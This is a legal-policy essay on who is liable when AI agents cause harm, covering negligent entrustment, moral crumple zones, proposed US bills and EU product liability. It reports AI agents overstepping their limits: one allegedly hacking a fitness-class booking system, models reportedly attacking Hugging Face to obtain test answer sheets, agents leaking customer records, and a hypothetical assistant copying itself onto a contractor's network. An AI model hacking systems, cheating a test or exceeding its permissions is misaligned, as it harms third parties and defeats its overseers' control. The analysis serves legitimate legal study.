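The AI agent can first be treated as the thing entrusted. A company might give an employee an agent that can write and run code on its servers, knowing that he sabotaged his last employer's systems. Or a developer might learn that a customer is using its agent to break into hospitals' computer systems, and leave the account open. These are ordinary entrustment cases, except that the thing entrusted is an AI agent instead of a car. The unfit party in both is a human being, and the wrong is obvious.

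But many of the cases that worry people involve no unfit human. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. The man's request was ordinary. If the AI agent is the car, he was a competent driver, so the doctrine does not cover what went wrong.

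It is usually better to treat the AI agent as the driver and ask who gave it passwords, payment cards or access to a database. That matches how people expect to use these systems. A summary of the proposed AI AGENT Act from Senator Warner's office (2026) describes "trusted custodial agents" that would shop, book travel and handle personal finances for their users. The bill would give these agents a duty of loyalty to the user, which would not in itself help a stranger harmed by the agent.

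On this reading, whoever controls the agent's access is responsible. At the retailer, that is mainly the head of operations, who connected the refund agent to the payment system and the customer records. The manager who gave it standing permission to pay up to $100 entrusted it with a smaller power. The clerk controls none of its access, so the first element of the test is missing or very weak against her. A claim against her would therefore have to be for ordinary carelessness in approving a refund.

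Negligent entrustment does not fit AI agents perfectly. Section 308 refers to a "third person" and § 390 to "another", which again raises the question of whether an AI agent counts as a person. As with the duty to supervise, that question matters less because the wrong is the human's own. Someone who drives a car knowing that it has bad brakes is negligent, even though the car is not a person. A claimant could plead ordinary negligence and use the entrustment test as a list of questions to ask.

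The kind of loss is a bigger problem. Section 390 covers physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to their property, and American courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The doctrine would suit an AI agent that controls a warehouse robot or a medical pump, but it suits a bank transfer less well, even if supplying a password is at least as close to handing over the dangerous thing as supplying the money was in *Vince*.

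### What counts as knowing that an AI agent is unfit

The two sections of the Restatement use slightly different words for knowledge, and the difference decides some cases. A person has "reason to know" something if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. A person "should know" something if a reasonable person in their position would have found it out, so only this standard can require someone to investigate.

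Suppose the developer publishes a long safety report, with one line disclosing that when testers gave the AI agent access to email, it sent customer records to outsiders in 3 of 200 tasks. At the retailer's volume of 200,000 refunds a year, that rate would mean 3,000 leaks a year. If the retailer's head of operations read that line and granted email access anyway, she knew of the danger. If she never opened the report and had seen no other hint of the problem, she arguably had no reason to know of it under § 390. Under § 308, a court would ask whether a careful person in her job would have read the report before connecting the agent to customers' records, and would probably find that such a person would have. A test that favors deployers who don't read safety reports is a poor one for AI agents, because so much of what anyone knows about the agents' faults is in documents that deployers can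 choose to ignore.

A warning from the vendor to the deployer is stronger evidence than a public report, because the deployer can't easily deny receiving it. An earlier failure by the same AI agent in the same job is stronger still. If the refund agent leaked records in March and the manager restored its access in April without changing anything, the claim looks like negligent retention, and she would find it hard to defend against.

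Failures elsewhere are harder to weigh. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI startup Hugging Face to get answer sheets during a test of their hacking ability, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Other incidents followed. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the company involved in the first such hack could plausibly claim it did not know its AI agents might do this. Kajunju argues that after the second, third or fourth hack, the next one is at a minimum "knowing".

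He was discussing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US criminal law on hacking, under which the argument is hard to make. Johnson explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. A company can know that its AI agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one of them is breaking into a particular computer at the time. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current statute.

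Kajunju's argument is much better suited to negligent entrustment, which has never required someone who lends a car to a drunk friend to know which pedestrian the friend will hit. Even there, the argument is strongest against the developers whose models did the hacking. A retailer whose refund agent has no tools for probing other people's networks can fairly reply that it deployed something different, though that reply is weaker if the agent runs on the same model and can run code.

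If the vendor emailed its warning to an engineer whose job was to deal with such warnings, the law will generally treat the company as having received it, but usually not the engineer's colleagues. The company can therefore be treated as knowing that its AI agent is unfit even though the person who signed the deployment form did not know. In that case, the claim should run against the company alone.

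### Dogs, horses and wild animals

Solicitors Journal reports that some commentators compare AI agents to animals. In common law countries, the keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if at fault or aware that it was dangerous. The keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable for bringing an unpredictable risk into the community. On this analogy, a predictable, low-risk AI tool would be like a domesticated animal, and a highly autonomous AI agent with broad permissions would be closer to a wild one.

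Knowing about a danger can lead to stricter liability in the law of animals than in negligent entrustment. Under the American Restatements, the keeper of a dog with a known and abnormal tendency to bite is liable for its bites even after taking the utmost care. Suppose the retailer knows its refund agent leaks records and installs a good filter, but the filter fails once. The retailer may avoid liability for negligent entrustment because it took a reasonable precaution, but it would be liable under the dog rule. That rule covers only harm that comes from the known tendency, so a visitor who trips over the sleeping dog would need a different claim.

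The comparison with wild animals is weaker than it first appears, because a tiger is dangerous by nature, while an AI agent's power to do harm depends heavily on what somebody lets it access. The same model may run one tool that drafts emails and another that moves money. Deciding whether an AI agent was "wild" would mostly mean examining its permissions, which the entrustment test already requires.

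The English case *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) shows a risk in the dog rule too. Something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of their field, bolted onto a main road and collided with a car. The keepers had not been negligent. Under the Animals Act 1971, however, keepers can be strictly liable for damage caused by a characteristic that the species normally shows only "in particular circumstances", if they knew of it. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that bolting when frightened was such a characteristic. It was enough that the keepers knew this about horses in general. If courts treated AI agents in the same way, anyone who knew that AI agents in general sometimes take drastic shortcuts under pressure could be liable for every such shortcut their own agent took.

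### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that divides responsibility for hacking between those who run AI agents and those who build them. A day earlier, Hawley had chaired a hearing on attacks such as the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on that attack. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it. But under existing law, prosecutors can't point to anyone whose intention matches the act.

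The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. It would treat the two groups differently:

| | Operators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| **What they must have known** | That their AI agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking | That their AI agent was capable of hacking, or they should have known it |
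| **What they must have done wrong** | Run the AI agent anyway | Failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| **Liability** | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

The operator's half resembles negligent entrustment with a much stricter knowledge requirement. A lender is liable for handing the keys to someone *likely* to drive dangerously, but an operator would apparently have to know that the AI agent *will* cause harm, which almost nobody who deploys one knows. A demanding test is defensible in a statute that can send people to prison, and it would protect an operator who had seen only general warnings. Hawley's outline two days before the announcement sounded broader. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that users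 would be liable for "reckless deployment", which would normally cover someone who saw a serious risk and took it.

The developer's half requires less. Most capable models can now write code that breaks into computer systems, so a developer can seldom deny that it should have known. Nearly every case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is a negligence test, and criminal penalties for negligence are unusual.

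The stricter test for developers fits their control over training and testing. But operators choose the AI agent's permissions, and under this scheme they could do so carelessly without breaking the statute. The victim would then have to rely on ordinary negligence. The definition of "operator" would also matter a good deal. If it includes an employee who starts the AI agent on her employer's instructions, only the knowledge requirement would protect her from prosecution.

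Ohm would go further. He suggested giving victims a right to sue developers and deployers for cyberattacks by their AI agents, with strict liability where such an attack causes death or serious physical injury, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also thought that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already address part of the problem.

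The bill had not become law by early December, and reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced it. LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they already had. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before the new one meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they are preparing their own proposals on company liability, so the idea may well outlast the bill. A separate proposal described by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act, would instead apply product liability law to AI systems.

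### The objection that everyone has been warned

Almost every AI product comes with a notice that it can make mistakes. Safety reports list deception, leaked data, deleted files and attempts to get round restrictions, and newspapers have covered the hacks. If all this counts as knowledge of unfitness, then everyone who deploys an AI agent knows it is unfit, and negligent entrustment becomes strict liability without any legislature having chosen it. Developers could also shift blame to their customers by adding more warnings. The customers of developers that published the most about their models' faults would then be the most exposed to liability.

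The reply starts with the example of lending a car to a competent adult, which is not negligent merely because everybody knows that drivers crash and sometimes kill people. That general knowledge does not show that this borrower is unfit, so to be negligent the lender must have information that distinguishes the borrower from an ordinary driver. The gun shop in *Delana* faced trial because it had received a telephone call about a named customer, rather than because of its general knowledge that guns kill.

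The warning "This AI may make mistakes" is true of every AI agent and every employee, so it gives the head of operations no reason to do one thing rather than another. She can tell which permission to withhold from a warning like "With email access, it sent records to outsiders in 3 of 200 tasks." A court could fairly treat the specific warning as giving her knowledge of the danger and the general one as giving her very little, in which case developers would gain nothing from padding their warnings. How closely the known danger has to match the harm that follows is a question of foreseeability. A general warning can still make it unreasonable to grant broad access without looking for something more specific. The worse the possible harm, the harder a deployer should look, as the Minnesota court said of landlords who hand out passkeys.

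This answers the objection under a negligence rule, but not under a rule like the one in *Mirvahedy*, where knowing how horses in general behave was enough. It also doesn't help when every AI agent on the market shares a real and well-known danger. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In entrustment cases, the comparison with an ordinary driver then fails, because the ordinary driver is dangerous too. A court would have to decide whether anyone should have been entrusting work to these agents, and a person who signed because every competitor already had would have a respectable defense.

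## The view that the person who approved is the wrong target

Under the older doctrines, a shopper can still sue the clerk who approves refunds if the clerk herself was careless. Another group of scholars thinks the clerk is usually the wrong person to sue, because other people built the AI agent, set its permissions and designed the screen she saw. Those people have less reason to do that work well if only the clerk is blamed.

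### Where the idea came from

The best-known version of this argument comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist who began with the history of autopilot and cruise control. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that the law kept focusing on human responsibility while machines took over more of the work. For decades, a US aviation regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does.

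In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a page for a 2016 conference where she presented the idea, explains that this happens because control has spread across many people and machines while the law and the public still look for an individual.

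### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on March 28, 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not get through because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

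Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they made bad decisions because the control room gave them wrong information, and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the system, but still wrote in its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

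Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and withdrew protections that normally prevent a stall. One junior pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Another tried to push it down, but neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

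French investigators listed several causes, including poor feedback from the system and inadequate training. American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of one story that Airbus had already recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Certification explains part of this. Under the official standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. Elish cites decades of research showing that people take over badly after long periods of watching a machine fly. But the standards apply to the software, and nobody certifies how the software and the pilot work together. When the combination fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame. A developer could similarly defend an AI agent by saying that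 it asked for approval when it was supposed to.

### More than a scapegoat

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, unlike ordinary scapegoating, where someone such as a manager knows the design was bad and blames the operator anyway. The certification rules, the control room and the first news reports all direct attention to the person at the controls, who has often made a real mistake. Firing a dishonest manager would therefore not solve the problem.

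Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. The *New York Times* called this a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first, when investigators had had months to find the cause. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way to tell that anything was wrong, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended.

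Her account therefore predicts the most misplaced blame after a sudden, public accident in which the system did roughly what its designers intended and a person visibly did something. A case where a clerk clicks yes and an AI agent then makes a terrible payment within its permissions fits this description closely. Similarly, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that if a chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, people blame the nurse assigned to check the chatbot for missing the mistake.

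A few famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. Elish also says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She thinks those perceptions can influence courts and official reports, but a lawyer who wants to protect approvers still needs a legal argument.

### The human as a liability shield

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, suggests that a company might put a human "in the loop" because the work needs two kinds of skill, because it wants someone to catch the machine's mistakes, or because it wants someone else to blame in court. American defendants have long argued that the injured person was careless too, and Tschider thinks that asking people to supervise AI gives defendants many more chances to argue this.

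Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump asks its user to confirm each dose. It proposes a dangerous one, she confirms it, and her injuries cost $100,000. If a jury puts 40% of the fault on her, she recovers $60,000 in most states. The manufacturer then pays $40,000 less because she confirmed the dose, though the confirmation step may have done little to protect her. In the few states that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, any fault of her own can defeat a negligence claim. Disclaimers and liability limits in the manufacturer's contract may reduce her recovery further.

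Tschider would shift liability to the humans *outside* the loop, who choose the data, design the system and test it. She proposes a statute that would give a regulator authority over design, testing and governance, cover system feedback and review, and let injured people sue.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price focus on what lawmakers do before an accident. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. They warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to supply an ability the algorithm lacks and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. The pair may instead have new weaknesses, as the Air France cockpit did.

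They propose that a law requiring human involvement should state the person's role, since correcting errors, explaining decisions to the people affected and absorbing liability are different jobs. They also want regulators to treat the human and the machine as one system, as they already do to some extent for railroads, nuclear plants and medical devices. Under these proposals, a law that required a clerk to approve refunds to catch false complaints would also have to make the retailer show her the original delivery record and give her enough time to read it.

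This would make it fairer to blame a clerk who then approved an obvious fraud, because she would have had a real chance to stop it. Tschider's approach protects the clerk even if her job stays impossible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that supervising some AI agents will remain impossible. When many agents make hundreds of decisions in quick succession across a network, no redesign of the approval screen will let a person review them all.

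Neither proposal protects everyone who gives approval. Neither the manager who gave the refund agent standing permission nor the head of operations who approved the deployment was involved in any particular refund. Both are outside the loop as *Humans in the Loop* defines it, and Tschider wants more of the liability to fall outside the loop.

### Three premises

The argument for sparing the approver can be reduced to three premises:

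1. Blame for harm should go to the people who had control over the risk.
2. The approver had little control over it.
3. Blaming the approver weakens the incentives of the people who had more.

The premise about control is plausible for punishment and discipline but less so for compensation. Mrs Weston (the learner driver) and blameless employers both have to pay for harm they could hardly have prevented. But unlike Mrs Weston, who was insured for driving, the clerk has no insurance for approving refunds, and unlike an employer, she keeps none of the savings. So someone who rejects the premise in general could still accept it for the clerk.

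How much control an approver had is a question of fact in each case. A court could ask whether she could see the relevant fact and had time to consider it, whether her employer would have let her refuse, and whether refusing would have prevented the harm. Elish's cases differ on these points. The Therac-25 technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. The Three Mile Island operators could tell that the plant had malfunctioned but lacked the information and authority to correct the problem. The Air France pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, though the system made that information hard for them to use. Evidence on how well people generally check machines is also relevant, but an approver who had a clear warning on her screen cannot rely on how people perform on average.

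The incentive premise can be tested with arithmetic. Suppose a better approval screen would cost the developer of the refund agent $60,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of harm to shoppers. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will build the screen. If courts put half the fault on the clerks who clicked yes, the developer pays only $50,000 and saves money by not building it. The clerks have a reason to want a better screen but no power to build one. They also can't pay their $50,000 share, so in practice the shoppers lose that money.

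Vicarious liability changes this result. If the retailers that employ the clerks have to pay for their carelessness, the retailers and the developer together still lose $100,000, so they would save money by agreeing to build the $60,000 screen. One large retailer could probably negotiate this, but a thousand small shops that each lose $50 a year would not bother. A victim may also be able to collect all the damages from the developer under joint and several liability, and the developer would then have to try to recover the clerks' share.

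Blaming the approver weakens incentives most when a developer can use her mistake to reduce what it owes, or when no company can take on the penalty for her. If a regulator suspends a nurse but takes no action over the software, there is very little pressure on anyone to fix it.

### Approvers who chose to delegate

The obvious reply is that approvers have a choice. They can refuse to let an AI agent do something they could have done themselves. If they let it act and benefit from the time it saves, they should not be able to disown the result.

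An owner has a much weaker complaint than an employee about paying for an AI agent's mistakes. If a woman who runs a small online shop gives an agent access to her payment account and it sends a customer's refund to a stranger, she may understand how the agent works no better than a retailer's clerk does. But she chose to use it, keeps the money it saves her and can disconnect it whenever she likes.

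This view is partly right about the manager. She set the $100 limit and can lower it, and she may earn a bonus if refunds become cheaper to process. She can fairly be held responsible for the limit and for ignoring reports of fraud. But if head office ordered her to automate 90% of refunds by June, she did not freely choose to delegate, and she has no control over how easily a false story leads the model to grant a refund.

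The junior employee gets the same wage whether the AI agent does well or badly. She did not choose the agent, and if she refuses too many of the day's 300 requests she may lose her job. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), an accountable person should have both a reason to fear punishment and the discretion to act differently. People in moral crumple zones, like this employee, have reason to fear punishment but lack that discretion.

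Even so, she can refuse a refund that is visibly going to the wrong account, so the reply applies if she approves it. Protecting her from blame for hidden errors does not require excusing that approval.

### Immunity for the user-in-charge

If the approver is the wrong target, the law still has to decide who should pay. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. It creates a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control while an authorized self-driving feature drives. If the car runs a red light by itself, the user-in-charge commits no driving offense. A company called the authorized self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and can be fined. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

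The person in the driving seat has immunity from prosecution, but an injured pedestrian can claim from the car's insurer under a separate Act of 2018 without proving that anyone was careless. This gives the victim somebody solvent to claim from. The insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The immunity depends on a demanding safety test. To be authorized, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching it so they can intervene immediately. A company cannot meet that test by promising that an attentive human will catch the car's mistakes. No public authority has certified refund agents in this way, and many companies rely on a human's approval because they do not trust the AI agent alone. Copying the immunity without the safety test would remove the human check and put nothing in its place.

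The best objection to the British rule concerns the handover from car to user. The car can signal that the user must take over, and after a transition period the user loses the immunity and is responsible for the driving again. The Act requires that the user have enough time to prepare, but the user may have been reading a book, and the Air France pilots show how badly such a handover can go. A similar rule for AI agents could make the clerk liable from the moment an agent "escalated" a problem to her.

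Pearson (2026), in an American law-journal comment, would go further and give end users of AI general protection from negligence claims, because AI models are too complex, unpredictable and quick to change for users to judge them. That reasoning fits the clerk well, but some end users make important choices. Even without understanding neural networks, a shop owner who gives an AI agent unlimited access to her customers' records can see that she could have given it less.

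### Making developers pay

Developers are the most popular alternative target. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The administration prefers to rely on existing law for this, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that some legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, partly because the developer and the customer both shape what a model does.

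The EU Product Liability Directive contains the new strict liability rules for AI systems and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

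Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable first. If it is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or another company in the supply chain. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive also weakens the liability shield that worries Tschider, because a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. If a defective medical AI agent injures a patient after a nurse carelessly approves its plan, the patient can still recover in full from the manufacturer. If the patient carelessly approved the plan herself, the court could reduce her damages.

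The best objection is that the directive covers too little of what AI agents do. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A shopper may have a claim under the directive if a retailer's AI agent deletes her family photographs, but not if the agent leaks her bank details and a thief takes $4,000, because that loss is purely financial. In many countries a developer may also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and developers of AI agents will probably try this defense often.

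The proposed American *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* covers businesses as well as consumers. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, a developer would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer, provided that the developer is in the case and can pay.

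If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer has to pay what the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. The bill would also bar enforcement of unreasonable limits on liability in contracts between developers and deployers, and require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers.

Bexis (2025) objects that the bill's findings seem to refer to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. A more serious problem is that the bill can let a careless deployer out of the federal case when the developer can pay. A retailer could give its refund agent access to every customer's medical purchases for no good reason and still be dropped from the case, as long as it hadn't modified or misused the agent. A victim might still sue the retailer under state law.

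The rule for absent developers could also hurt individuals. The bill defines a deployer to include a person who uses an AI system for personal purposes. If the company that supplied someone's personal AI assistant has since failed, that user might therefore owe a stranger everything the company would have owed. The user's right to recover the money from the bankrupt company would be worth very little.

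On October 7, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care, which makes the draft stricter than most of the claims in the AI LEAD Act. Such a rule would fill a gap in the law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

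The objection is that a developer does not choose what each customer connects to its AI agent. If the developer has to pay for every accident, a retailer using the agent has less reason to keep its permissions narrow. A developer that sells access to its agent can respond as an insurer would, by charging more for risky uses or refusing them, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download can do neither.

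The *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a bill that could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. Each one's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The developer of a frontier model would be treated as its manufacturer unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers, so a small retailer could not sign away its protection in terms it had no power to negotiate.

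These measures make it less useful to sue the clerk, since the victim can sue a richer defendant and has less to prove against it. But none of them gives her immunity. A professional body could still discipline a nurse for an approval, and a prosecutor could still charge the test driver of a self-driving car, as happened after Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

### Letting the AI agent pay

Another proposal is to give AI agents their own money to lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet, and he taps yes with almost no idea what he is approving. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' AI agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his house has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell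 which one made the decision.

Their solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a legal entity that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each legally effective action would need the A-corp's digital certificate, so an investigator could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. AI managers could give other agents limited permission to act under the certificate.

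If an A-corp caused harm, it would pay first, from its own assets, which would solve the problem Lior raises that an AI agent has nothing to pay with. Its owners would be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also expect this arrangement to influence the AI agents directly. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and would achieve less if they lost them by paying damages. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect agents to take precautions, whether or not they care about the law, and to avoid sharing control with other agents that might waste the money.

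The best objection is that an A-corp's owners decide how much money to put into it. An A-corp with $50,000 that causes $2 million of damage can pay victims only 2.5 cents on the dollar, and they may get nothing more unless the owners were careless. A retailer could also hire an A-corp to handle refunds and then argue that it was an independent contractor. That would help the clerk but let the retailer avoid the vicarious liability it would have for human staff. The threat of losing money may also fail to deter an AI agent that has nearly completed its goal, since it no longer needs the money.

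Compulsory insurance would solve part of the funding problem. Legislation could require a minimum amount of cover before an A-corp can be registered or a company can deploy a high-risk AI agent. The insurer would pay first and could charge more for agents with broad permissions or poor records. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. A company that would never have to pay a claim has nothing to insure against, and its premium would barely reflect the harm it causes. Compulsory insurance would therefore still need legal rules on who is liable.

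### The case for adapting existing law

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks much of this invention is unnecessary. He argues that AI agents resemble other products more than scholars usually admit, and that tort law has dealt with similar problems before. For example, uncertainty about what an AI agent caused resembles uncertainty about whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment, and courts already have ways of handling the latter.

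Herbosch therefore proposes specific changes, one of which is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is bad. A company is usually liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a claimant who alleges a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Under Herbosch's proposal, if a refund agent confused two customers because its training data was full of mislabeled records, a victim could recover from the developer without showing that a safer design was feasible.

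He also separates people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people who had no choice, such as a patient whose hospital uses one without telling them. He accepts that AI can benefit people who do not pay for it. If a hospital's AI agent helps prevent infections across a city, making the hospital bear every cost of the agent's mistakes could lead it to use the agent too little.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also starts from existing law. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), he, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that an American developer already faces considerable liability if it fails to take reasonable care and its model causes serious harm. Falling behind the industry's leading practices on testing and safeguards would increase the risk of liability. They were much less certain how courts would treat a developer whose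 model someone else had misused, and expected states to differ. On this view, legislatures could clarify particular points without replacing the whole system.

Judges can start adapting existing law now and adjust the rules as cases arrive. This would also protect many approvers without any new immunity, since a clerk with 300 requests a day and no access to the delivery records should often win a negligence case. But she might still have to defend a lawsuit, and the injured shopper would still need to find a careless developer or deployer, or a defect in the product.

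## What the person who signed off could foresee

A person accused of carelessly approving an AI agent will often reply that she could not have foreseen the harm. How good a defense this is depends on whether she had to foresee that someone was at risk, the type of harm they would suffer, or the exact way it would happen.

According to IMDA's paper, a defendant in a negligence case owes a duty of care only if she could reasonably foresee a risk of harm to the person who was hurt. She is liable only for types of harm she could reasonably foresee, but she generally need not have foreseen how the harm would come about.

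### Risk, type and manner

Two cases from the early 1960s established most of this. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that the company did not have to pay for the fire damage. It could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but fire was a different type of damage.

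In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporized and exploded, and severely burned the boy. The House of Lords found for him even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because anyone could have expected a child playing with a paraffin lamp to burn himself.

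Most accidents have some freakish detail, and careless people would usually escape liability if that detail excused them. Suppose someone carelessly gives the retailer's refund agent access to customers' bank details, and the agent leaks them. It makes no difference to liability whether the agent emails the details to a courier or posts them on a public web page.

A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued separately, with different evidence, and this time the judge found that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small chance of fire. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the Privy Council held the same company liable, because a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk of serious damage that costs nothing to remove. An approver might think there is only a one in 1,000 chance each year that an AI agent will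 use a forgotten password to destroy records worth $2 million. The average loss is still $2,000 a year, and deleting the password takes a few minutes.

### How broadly to describe the harm

The type of harm is often hard to separate from the manner in which it happens. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided soon after *Hughes*, a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the cover reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted and burned a worker nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, although a splash would have burned him too.

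In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), two teenagers jacked up an abandoned boat on council land to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralyzed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children might climb on the boat and fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and injuring themselves, and ruled for the injured boy.

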